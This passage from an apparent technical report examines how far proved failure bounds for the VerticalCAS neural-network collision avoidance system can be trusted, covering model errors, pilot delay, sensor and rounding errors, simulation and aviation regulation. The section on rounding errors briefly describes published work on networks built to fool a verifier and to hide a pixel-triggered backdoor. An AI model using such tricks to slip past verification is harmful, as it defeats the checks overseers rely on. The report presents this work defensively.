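Small errors like this add up over an encounter. Write $T$ for the modelled transition probabilities and $\tilde T$ for the real ones, both with the network choosing the advisories. Let $p_k$ and $\tilde p_k$ be the corresponding failure probabilities with $k$ seconds left. Then

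$$\tilde p_k(s) - p_k(s) = \sum_{s'} \left(\tilde T - T\right) p_{k-1}(s') + \sum_{s'} \tilde T \left(\tilde p_{k-1}(s') - p_{k-1}(s')\right).$$

If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, the first sum is at most $\varepsilon$, because failure probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The second sum is an average of the differences one second later. The difference is zero when no time is left, and each second adds at most $\varepsilon$, so the difference with $k$ seconds left is at most $k\varepsilon$. For a 40-second encounter and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound rises by 0.04, from 0.0605 to 0.1005.

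*On the effect of perturbation of conditional probabilities in total variation* (2013) proves this in a more general setting, where the real probabilities may depend on the whole history of the encounter. It also proves a slightly tighter limit, $1-(1-\varepsilon)^{40}$, which is 0.039 here. The proof pairs each real encounter with a modelled one so that, each second, both take the same step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The two can end differently only if their steps differ at least once. Even with this limit, an error of 0.01 per second raises the bound to 0.39.

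Both limits are pessimistic because they are calculated as though every departure from the model could turn a certain miss into a certain NMAC. Suppose the failure probability one second later is 0.02 if the pilot responds correctly and 0.10 otherwise. Raising the chance of a wrong response from 0.20 to 0.22 adds only $0.02 \times (0.10 - 0.02) = 0.0016$ to the failure probability, whereas the general formula allows for an increase of 0.02. An analyst can get a less pessimistic limit by giving each uncertain probability a range and repeating the backward calculation with the worst values in the ranges, as in an interval Markov decision process.

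The model allows only three exact accelerations for each response, but real aircraft can have any acceleration in between. Using ranges for the probabilities doesn't correct this error. The total variation distance between a distribution on three exact values and a smooth distribution is 1, the maximum, so the formulas above give no useful bound.

One remedy is to replace each exact acceleration with a narrow band and assume the worst acceleration inside it. The bands have to be very narrow because the worst case can persist. If they are 1 ft/s² wide, the acceleration can stay 0.5 ft/s² away from the middle for 40 seconds, which moves an aircraft 400 ft. Bands of 0.1 ft/s² reduce this to 40 ft, but covering the range of accelerations for both aircraft then takes more than 21,000 combinations per second instead of nine.

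### Ranges estimated from data

Engineers can set the ranges by judgment. If the ranges are correct, the resulting guarantee needs no confidence level. Flight records are better evidence, but estimating a 20 percent chance of a wrong response to within 0.1 percentage points, at 95 percent confidence, takes about 615,000 independent one-second observations, or about 170 hours of flight under alerts.

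Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, show how to combine measurements with a proof. In their setting, the next state is a function of the present state and the control input, plus a random disturbance with an unknown distribution. They divide the states into cells and collect samples of the disturbance. For each action, they know a region that contains the next state before the disturbance acts. They then estimate the probability of landing in a given target cell in three steps:

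1. Shift the region by each sampled disturbance.
2. Count the samples that put the whole region inside the target cell, and those that put at least part of it there.
3. Use the first count to calculate a Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the probability, and the second to calculate an upper limit.

Suppose that, out of 10,000 samples, 1,900 put the whole region in the target cell and 2,100 put at least part of it there. At 95 percent confidence, the range for this transition's probability is 0.18 to 0.22. But the calculation uses every transition in the model, so all the ranges must be right at once. With a million transitions, the union bound allows each range an error probability of only 0.05/1,000,000, which widens this one to between 0.17 and 0.23.

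Nazeri and colleagues used this method to design policies for a pendulum, an oscillator and a car-parking task, with an overall confidence level of 95 percent. Their proofs give a lower limit on the probability of reaching a goal safely, but the same ranges could also give an upper limit on the failure probability of an existing policy.

The guarantee still covers every starting state, but it now has a confidence level of 95 percent. If the data happen to be unrepresentative and some range is wrong, the bound might fail in any number of states, so the 95 percent is not the share of states or encounters in which the bound holds.

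The method assumes that the disturbances are independent and have the same distribution in every state, and that the analyst knows a limit on how quickly the function can change. Nazeri and colleagues say that the amount of data required restricts the method to systems with few state variables.

VerticalCAS would need fewer ranges because its dynamics depend on 18 probabilities, three for each of the ownship's five responses and three for the intruder. With 10,000 independent observations of a response, a measured wrong-way rate of 20 percent would have a range of about 18.8 to 21.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence for all 18 ranges together. This assumes that pilots respond to "climb" the same way in every encounter. The analyst also cannot treat 30 consecutive seconds from one pilot as 30 independent observations.

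### What the model leaves out

A model that wrongly treats a pilot's responses as independent from second to second can have the right probability for each second and still greatly underestimate the probability of an NMAC. In the earlier example, an NMAC required nine wrong responses in a row, each with an independent 20 percent chance, so the failure probability was 0.0000005. Suppose instead that one pilot in five misunderstands the instruction to descend and climbs throughout. The chance of a wrong response in any given second is still 20 percent, but the failure probability is 0.2, about 390,000 times higher.

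To find this error, the analyst has to compare whole sequences with flight data, for example by checking how often one wrong response follows another. Comparing second-by-second frequencies would not reveal it. The analyst can correct the model by adding a state variable for whether the pilot has misunderstood. This doubles the number of cells but doesn't change the sets of possible advisories, because the new variable is not an input to the network.

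The intruder's accelerations are also independent, so they mostly cancel out. An intruder that accelerates upward at $g/8$ until it reaches 100 ft/s would climb about 2,700 ft in 40 seconds. In the model, this requires 25 identical choices in a row, which has a probability of about one in a trillion, but a real pilot could do it by starting a climb.

Another simplification in the model is that $\tau$ falls by exactly one each second. In a real encounter, a turn by either aircraft could cut it from 30 to 10 at once. An analyst who knows how often such jumps happen can add them to the model as extra outcomes. If $\tau$ can also rise, because an intruder turns away and then comes back, the model has loops and a single backward pass is no longer enough.

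Julian and Kochenderfer tested late starts for HorizontalCAS, the companion system that advises turns. They proved that no NMAC could occur if the network took over while the ownship could still fly straight for 24 seconds and stay at least 2,000 ft from the intruder. When they reduced the time to 20 seconds, an NMAC became reachable in their over-approximated model.

The VerticalCAS model also has a single intruder that never reacts to the ownship. A real intruder may have its own collision avoidance system, and the two systems' advisories may increase the separation or send both aircraft the same way. To represent this, the analyst would have to add the intruder's previous advisory to the state, which could multiply the number of cells by nine. Including a second intruder is much harder, because its altitude, vertical rate and countdown would multiply the size of a uniform grid by about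 21 million.

Finally, Katz and colleagues count an NMAC only if the aircraft are less than 100 ft apart vertically when $\tau$ reaches zero. This is reasonable if the aircraft meet head-on at 1,000 ft/s, because they are within 500 ft of each other for only about a second. But if one overtakes the other at 20 ft/s, they stay that close for up to 50 seconds. A vertical gap of 150 ft shrinking at 10 ft/s then becomes an NMAC just over five seconds after the model records a safe ending.

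The analyst can fix this by continuing the calculation with $\tau$ held at zero and counting any NMAC in the extra seconds. Julian and Kochenderfer did the equivalent in their reachability proof, where the set of reachable states stopped changing 29 seconds after $\tau$ reached zero. The extra seconds could only raise the bound of 0.0605 or leave it unchanged.

### Pilots who respond late

Katz and colleagues call their pilot model conservative. Its 20 percent chance of a wrong response supports that, but its response delay does not. The modelled pilot responds to each advisory after one second, whereas the simulated pilots in the ACAS X study by Lee and colleagues took five seconds.

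Julian and Kochenderfer analyzed the 2019 VerticalCAS networks with a three-second pilot delay, an intruder in level flight and otherwise ideal responses. Their analysis let the pilot follow any of the last three advisories. Many NMACs became reachable, which they traced to repeated reversals in the advice. If the intruder is just above the ownship, the network advises a descent. A pilot still following an earlier instruction to climb may pass above the intruder, and the network then switches its advice to "climb", so the pilot begins the descent after it has stopped being the right response.

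They added a rule outside the network that allows one reversal and then repeats the previous advisory whenever the network would reverse again. With this rule, they proved that no NMAC was reachable despite the delay. The proof therefore covers the network only when it is combined with the rule.

No one appears to have published a probability bound with a three-second delay. The state would have to include three previous advisories instead of one, which could multiply the number of cells by 81. The calculation with one already took ten days.

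### Sensor errors

The network in the VerticalCAS analysis receives the exact altitudes, vertical rates and countdown. If real measurements have a firm error limit, the analyst can allow for it by enlarging each cell before running the verifier. For example, if the measured altitude difference can be wrong by up to 50 ft in either direction, a cell 7.8 ft high becomes 107.8 ft high. The verifier then finds every advisory the network could give for any possible measurement. The aircraft's motion still starts from the original cell, because a measurement error doesn't change the aircraft's position.

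Julian and Kochenderfer analyzed HorizontalCAS with a position error of up to 5 percent of the distance to the intruder. At a distance of 20,000 ft, the error could be up to 1,000 ft in each direction. ReluVal took about 100 times as long as it had without the error, and they could not prove the system safe. In many of the enlarged cells, the network could advise either a strong left turn or a strong right turn, whatever it had advised before. The analysis therefore had to allow for continual reversals that led to an NMAC.

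The analysis let the error take its worst value every second, but real errors may partly cancel out, so this result doesn't show that a 5 percent error would cause NMACs in practice. As they did for pilot delay, Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalizing reversals more heavily or limiting them with an outside rule.

Many sensors have no firm error limit. For these sensors, the analyst can choose a limit that the error rarely exceeds and add to the bound the probability that the error exceeds it during the encounter. The same method works for the acceleration limits in a reachability proof.

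ACAS X handles uncertainty by averaging the scores over a set of likely states, so it can give an advisory that does not have the highest score in any of them. Suppose two states are equally likely, and the scores for "climb", "descend" and "clear of conflict" are 10, 0 and 7 in one state, and 0, 10 and 7 in the other. The averages are 5, 5 and 7, so the system gives "clear of conflict". If a verifier excludes every advisory that does not have the highest score at any individual point, it will wrongly exclude this one. It is safe to exclude an advisory only if one particular alternative scores higher at every point in the enlarged cell, because that alternative will then also have the higher average.

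### Rounding errors in the deployed network

Computers store most numbers in floating point, a format with limited precision, and round the result of each calculation, so the order of operations can matter. In double precision, adding 2,020 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 2,020 gives 2,020. A verifier that ignores rounding may prove a property of the ideal network that is false for the network on the aircraft.

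Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, demonstrated this with image classifiers. They reduced the brightness of each test image until a verifier called MIPVerify could only just prove that small changes to the pixels would not alter the classification. They then searched for a small change that did alter it when they ran the network with standard software, and found one in 82 of 320 cases. The success rate ranged from 1 in 32 images to 25 in 32, depending on the data and on how the software did the arithmetic. These rates are not typical, because Jia and Rinard deliberately used images at the edge of what the verifier could prove.

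A malicious designer can cause much larger errors. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks that exploit rounding. One unit adds a huge number, a small signal and the negative of the huge number, and the order of addition determines whether rounding erases the signal. MIPVerify wrongly reported that these networks satisfied the property it was checking. The researchers used the same trick to hide a backdoor that a single bright pixel could trigger.

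Zombori and colleagues also conclude that ReluVal, the verifier used for the VerticalCAS bound, is "not completely reliable in its published form". ReluVal rounds its final bounds outward, but it calculates the coefficients of its linear formulas in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

Rounding error probably has very little effect on the bound of 0.0605. Nobody designed VerticalCAS to exploit it, and it can change an advisory only where two scores are almost equal. Most such states lie in cells whose sets already contain both advisories. However, the deployed network might give an advisory that is missing from $\mathcal{A}_c$ if the verifier finds that one advisory has the highest score throughout the cell, but by less than the rounding error.

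The analyst can close this gap by excluding advisory $a$ only when a rival $b$ wins by some margin $m$:

$$Q_b(s) - Q_a(s) > m \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in } c.$$

The margin must exceed a proven bound on the rounding errors in both the verifier and the deployed network. Jia and Rinard warn against picking a margin just because it looks large enough. A proven bound should be practical to calculate for VerticalCAS, because each unit in most of its layers adds only 25 products and a constant. In single precision, the rounding error of such a sum is less than two millionths of the sum of its terms' absolute values.

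Such a limit applies only to the arithmetic that the analyst assumed. If engineers later store the weights in 16 bits, they have to repeat the analysis with the new weights and precision. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers state what they require of the deployed software. They also suggest restricting the weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough, rounding to the nearest permitted value removes all the numerical error.

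The most direct approach is to verify the program that will run on the aircraft. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests this approach on networks written in C, using tools that model floating-point arithmetic exactly. It finds the approach feasible in principle, but current tools can't handle the scale of the problem, and half of the tools tested gave a significant number of wrong answers.

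### What simulation and flight data can reveal

A simulation that uses the same dynamics model as the proof shares that model's faults, though it can catch mistakes in the proof and the software. Making a simulator more realistic is also much easier than extending a proof. For example, modeling a longer pilot delay may take a few lines of code in a simulator, but the backward calculation would require many more cells.

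| Fault | Simulation with the same model | What could reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong probabilities | shares it | records of how pilots and aircraft respond |
| Persistent or late responses | shares it | records of whole encounters; a simulator with such pilots |
| Turning or responding intruder; NMAC after $\tau = 0$ | shares it | a simulator with full three-dimensional motion |
| Sensor error | shares it | flight tests; a simulator with realistic sensors |
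| Advisory missing from $\mathcal{A}_c$ | can catch it | running the deployed software at many points in each cell |

Suppose a more realistic simulator produces 100 NMACs in 1,000 encounters from one state in $S_0$. The 95 percent interval is 0.082 to 0.120, which lies entirely above 0.0605, so the guarantee almost certainly fails in that simulator. An estimate below 0.0605 would not show that the assumptions hold, because the bound can be loose. If a three-second delay raised the failure probability from 0.01 to 0.05, the result would still be below the bound. The analyst should therefore compare simulations with and without the delay, instead of comparing each one only with 0.0605.

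Random simulation is also unlikely to find rounding errors, because the affected states may fill only a tiny part of a cell. Jia and Rinard had to search for these errors deliberately.

Once a system is in service, a monitor can warn when an encounter leaves the conditions that the analysis covered. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to define those conditions from recorded states. Each recorded state contributes a score that is highest at that point and fades with distance, and a new state counts as inside if its combined score is high enough. The method was tested on vertical collision avoidance data with 622,110 recorded states. More than 99 percent of the test states it accepted were inside the known operating conditions, compared with 79 percent of all the test states. But with a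 threshold meant to reject 10 percent of valid recorded states, it accepted only 59 percent of the test states that were inside those conditions, because the recordings left large areas empty.

Christensen and colleagues point out that a state can be inside the recorded conditions and still be unsafe. Monitoring one state at a time also can't show whether the model's transition probabilities are right. If pilots respond the wrong way 30 percent of the time instead of the assumed 20, the aircraft may never leave the usual range of altitudes and vertical rates. To detect the error, engineers have to compare the recorded accelerations with the model's probabilities. A few hundred independent responses would usually be enough to distinguish 30 percent from 20.

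## Using both kinds of evidence to approve a system

Regulators approved TCAS and ACAS Xa mainly on evidence from simulations and flight tests, and they continue to check such systems in service. A proved bound can add to this evidence but can't replace it.

### What approval has rested on

The process starts with standards committees, which bring together regulators, manufacturers, pilots and air traffic controllers. For ACAS X, the standards they agreed on include the decision logic, written as computer code. Katz and colleagues explain in their 2025 review that groups outside the design team often evaluate the system too. Aviation authorities then approve the equipment and its installation on each type of aircraft.

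The main safety figure is the risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. Analysts estimate it by simulating the same encounters with and without the system.

Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold if one aircraft carries it. If both aircraft carry it and both crews follow its advisories, the reduction is about 62-fold. If NMACs fall in the same proportion, the risk ratios are about 0.125 and 0.016.

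A risk ratio combines the NMACs that a system fails to prevent with those it causes. Suppose 1,000 simulated encounters would end in an NMAC without the system. If the system prevents 900 of these but causes 25 NMACs in encounters that would have been harmless, the ratio is (100 + 25)/1,000 = 0.125. The two counts are worth asking for separately, because some of the 100 may have been unavoidable, but the 25 would not have happened without the system.

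Developers also look for weaknesses with adaptive stress testing, or by pushing vertical rates, accelerations and miss distances to extremes.

Flight tests involve far fewer encounters. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted ones in two major tests, all designed to keep the aircraft safely apart. Even if these had been random encounters, 279 without an NMAC would show only that the probability was below 0.011, at 95 percent confidence. The team instead used the tests to check the simulator, get pilots' opinions of the alerts and find several performance problems. A nine-month evaluation in ordinary US operations then led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking software.

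Once a system is in service, it broadcasts a message every time it tells a pilot to maneuver. Analysts compare these messages with surveillance data to look for unnecessary or harmful advisories. Collisions are too rare to be useful for monitoring. Jet transports fly more than 75 million hours a year and collide about once every 650 million hours, or roughly once every nine years. To show with 95 percent confidence that this rate was no higher under a new system, an authority would need almost two billion flight hours without a collision, which is 26 years of worldwide jet traffic.

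The collision rate also depends on airspace design and air traffic control, so it doesn't measure the effect of TCAS alone. US general aviation has about one mid-air collision in 4 million flight hours. Few of these aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, but their pilots also rely more on seeing each other and often fly near busy airports.

### What a bound of 0.0605 adds

An analyst can compare the VerticalCAS bound with the jet collision rate by converting the bound to an hourly NMAC rate, as before, and multiplying by the share of NMACs that end in a collision. The table below uses 0.1 for that share and assumes that every encounter begins in a state the bound covers. The encounter rate in the first row is Lincoln Laboratory's estimate, and the other two are illustrative assumptions.

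| Encounter rate | NMACs, at most | Collisions, at most | Multiple of the present jet rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| one per 48 flight hours | one per 790 hours | one per 7,900 hours | 82,000 |
| one per 100 flight hours | one per 1,650 hours | one per 16,500 hours | 39,000 |
| one per 10,000 flight hours | one per 165,000 hours | one per 1.65 million hours | 390 |

With one encounter per 100 hours, the bound would have to be about 0.0000015 to show that there is at most one collision in 650 million hours. Using smaller cells could not lower the bound that far if even one starting state has a true failure probability of 0.00001 under the model.

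An analyst can get a lower limit on the average by using each cell's own bound, weighted by the fraction of encounters $D(c)$ that begin there:

$$\bar p \le \sum_c D(c)\, U(c).$$

Suppose 90 percent of encounters begin in cells with a bound of 0.0001, 9 percent in cells with a bound of 0.005, and 1 percent in cells with a bound of 0.0605. The average failure probability is then at most 0.0011, about 53 times lower than the worst-case bound. But this figure depends on the encounter model. With one encounter per 100 hours, it would still allow a collision rate about 740 times the present one.

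The bound also says little about how much the network helps. Suppose both aircraft start in level flight at the same altitude with 40 seconds left, and the ownship never receives an advisory other than "clear of conflict". The model's random accelerations spread the final altitude difference in roughly a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1,360 ft. Ignoring the limit on vertical rates, the probability that the aircraft end less than 100 ft apart is about

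$$\frac{200}{1{,}360\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.059.$$

For level-flight starts, the proved bound on the probability of a near mid-air collision with the network is 0.0473, so the risk ratio from this state is at most about 0.8. The true ratio may be much lower. The overall bound of 0.0605 is slightly higher than the probability with no alerts.

The bound shows that, under the model, no starting state at $\tau = 40$ leads to almost certain failure, which random simulation can't establish because it could miss a very small region of such states.

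### What regulators ask of machine learning

Regulators do not usually ask for a failure probability for conventional software. They treat only hardware as failing at random and control software errors by requiring a strict development process. The strictest requirements, levels A and B, apply where an error could have the most serious consequences.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, extends this approach to neural networks in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. In Issue 02, from March 2024, EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which the network will operate and to detect inputs outside them. Applicants must test the network on data not used for training, including edge cases, and plan what to record in service. If the safety assessment is quantitative, they must also conservatively estimate how often the network will fail.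 EASA cautions that error rates from test data are averages and asks applicants to account for this.

Applicants also have to limit how much worse the network could perform in operation than in training. EASA gives an example from statistical learning theory. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is below

$$\sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of random training examples and $d$ measures how flexible the type of network is. Take four million examples, $\delta = 0.05$ and $d = 3{,}000$, roughly the number of weights in one VerticalCAS network. The formula then allows the share of wrong advisories to be almost 8 percentage points higher in operation than in training. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks, and accepts a large separate test set as an alternative.

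EASA describes formal methods as promising for showing robustness but so far limited to "local evaluations". The VerticalCAS analysis could cover the entire input space of its networks because they are small.

A more serious obstacle is that EASA will initially reject applications that use machine learning in level A or B components. An applicant with a network that chooses collision avoidance advisories would have to justify a lower level, which could be difficult because a wrong advisory can steer an aircraft toward the intruder.

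EASA is still developing formal rules, and Issue 02 is not definitive guidance. EASA published a first proposal in November 2025. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's outline of the rulemaking task, names Issue 02 as the basis for this work. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation.

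In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by August 12. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with a remote human or no human. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a September conference, still described it as a proposal.

The FAA, the US regulator, has started with individual projects instead of general guidance. Its 2024 roadmap sets no detailed certification rules, but favors starting with low-risk uses and with networks that stop learning before they enter service. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a case in which Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, replaced a cruise-altitude calculation with a small network. The function only advises the pilot and is at level D, well below A and B.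 The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that the network met the existing rules.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed properties that applicants should measure in the network they deploy, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, a joint US and European standard for machine learning was due in mid-2026, but its first version would cover only levels C and D.

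### Safety Nets

Another approach is to show that a network gives the same advisories as a table that regulators already trust. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), did this for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS with Safety Nets, which pair each network with a table that corrects its errors at the grid points. The system first looks up the state in this error table and uses the network only if there is no entry.

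A poor network can't make the combined system less accurate at the grid points, because the error table simply becomes larger. Christensen and colleagues therefore looked for the network design that would take up the least space overall. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units generally worked best. The table gives their results in mebibytes (MiB), each about 1.05 million bytes, and adds the space that a plain list of advisories would need at one byte per grid point:

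| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 36.5 million | 2.15 million |
| Points where the networks alone match the table | 97.77% | 99.65% |
| Networks | 1.44 MiB | 3.22 MiB |
| Error table | 221.40 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
| Complete Safety Net | 222.83 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories | 35 MiB | 2.1 MiB |

A plain list of the best advisory at each point on the same grids takes less space than either Safety Net. The saving looks large because Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with an ACAS X table of at least 4 GiB. That table is for a different system and stores a score for every advisory, whereas their networks learned only which advisory scores best. They estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VerticalCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but a compact plain list would need only about 17 MiB, because nine advisories fit in four bits.

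Discarding the scores has another cost, because ACAS X needs them to handle uncertain states and multiple intruders.

The exact match proves fidelity to the table, but it doesn't give the probability of an NMAC. If the table leads two aircraft into an NMAC, a perfect copy will too. The copy would also reproduce an error like the one Katz and colleagues found in the VerticalCAS policy, and still pass its check. Many wrong advisories may be harmless, so the networks' 2.23 percent error rate before correction doesn't mean 2.23 percent more NMACs.

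Real aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point. The Safety Net rounds each state to the nearest grid point, but the original system interpolates the scores between points, and the two methods can give opposite advisories. Suppose "climb" scores 10 at one grid point and 0 at the next, while "descend" scores 9 at both. For a state 40 percent of the way from the first point to the second, the interpolated scores are 6 for "climb" and 9 for "descend", so the original system advises a descent. The Safety Net rounds to the first point and advises a climb.

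At high vertical rates the grid points are 10 ft/s apart, so rounding can change a rate by up to 5 ft/s, which adds up to 200 ft of altitude over 40 seconds. An earlier Safety Net, built by Damour and colleagues in 2021, avoided this problem by using verifiers to compare the network with the table over whole boxes of states, but it covered only $\tau = 0$ and one fixed speed for each aircraft.

Christensen and colleagues argue that their exhaustive check meets several of EASA's objectives, including the limit on how much worse a network could perform in operation. They say this drop in performance is exactly zero, which is true only at the grid points. The argument is also their own reading of the guidance, not a ruling by EASA. They trained and tested on the same points, although EASA normally requires separate test data. They reason that the network only has to memorize a finite table.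 That is a fair argument for the grid, but the states between its points remain untested.

The two kinds of check would be useful together. A Safety Net gives a single advisory throughout each rounding region, so an analyst could draw cell boundaries along the edges of those regions and know the advisory in every cell without a verifier. The backward calculation would then bound the NMAC probability for the complete system, including its rounding.

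### A procedure for a reviewer

Before looking at any number, a reviewer should write down the claim it is meant to support and ask for matching evidence:

| Claim | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| The system reduces risk in present traffic | a risk ratio with a confidence interval, from encounters that the developers did not use for tuning; separate counts of NMACs prevented and caused; the age and coverage of the encounter model |
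| No starting state in a given set is very dangerous | a proved bound, the exact set and the dynamics model; simulations from the cells with the highest bounds |
| The network reproduces a trusted table | a comparison at every grid point; a proof that covers the states in between |
| Collisions are rarer than a given hourly rate | the encounter rate, the average NMAC probability and the share of NMACs that are collisions, each with its uncertainty |
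| The model matches real aircraft | records of how pilots respond; results from a more detailed simulator; a plan for monitoring in service |

If a bound and an estimate seem to disagree, the reviewer should first check that they refer to the same starting states, dynamics model and definition of an NMAC. An average far below a worst-case bound is normal. For an estimate from a single state, the next step depends on where its confidence interval lies:

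1. **The whole interval is below the bound.** The two results are compatible. Use the estimate for that state and the bound for the worst case. If a tighter bound could change the decision, ask for smaller cells.
2. **The interval contains the bound.** Ask for more simulations.
3. **The whole interval is above the bound, and both use the same dynamics model.** Repeat the simulations with new random numbers. If the conflict remains, either the proof or the software is wrong, and nobody should rely on the bound until someone finds the error. Replay the encounters that ended in an NMAC, one second at a time. Check that each advisory is in the set $\mathcal{A}_c$ for its cell and that each next state is in a cell the analysis considered reachable. A failed check shows where to look. If every check passes, compare the probabilities in the two programs and recalculate the bounds for the cells along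 the path.
4. **The whole interval is above the bound, and the simulator is more realistic.** The bound does not hold under the more realistic conditions. Add the simulator's extra features one at a time, such as slower pilots or noisy sensors, to find which ones raise the failure probability. The applicant then has to include them in the proof, change the system or restrict where it may operate.
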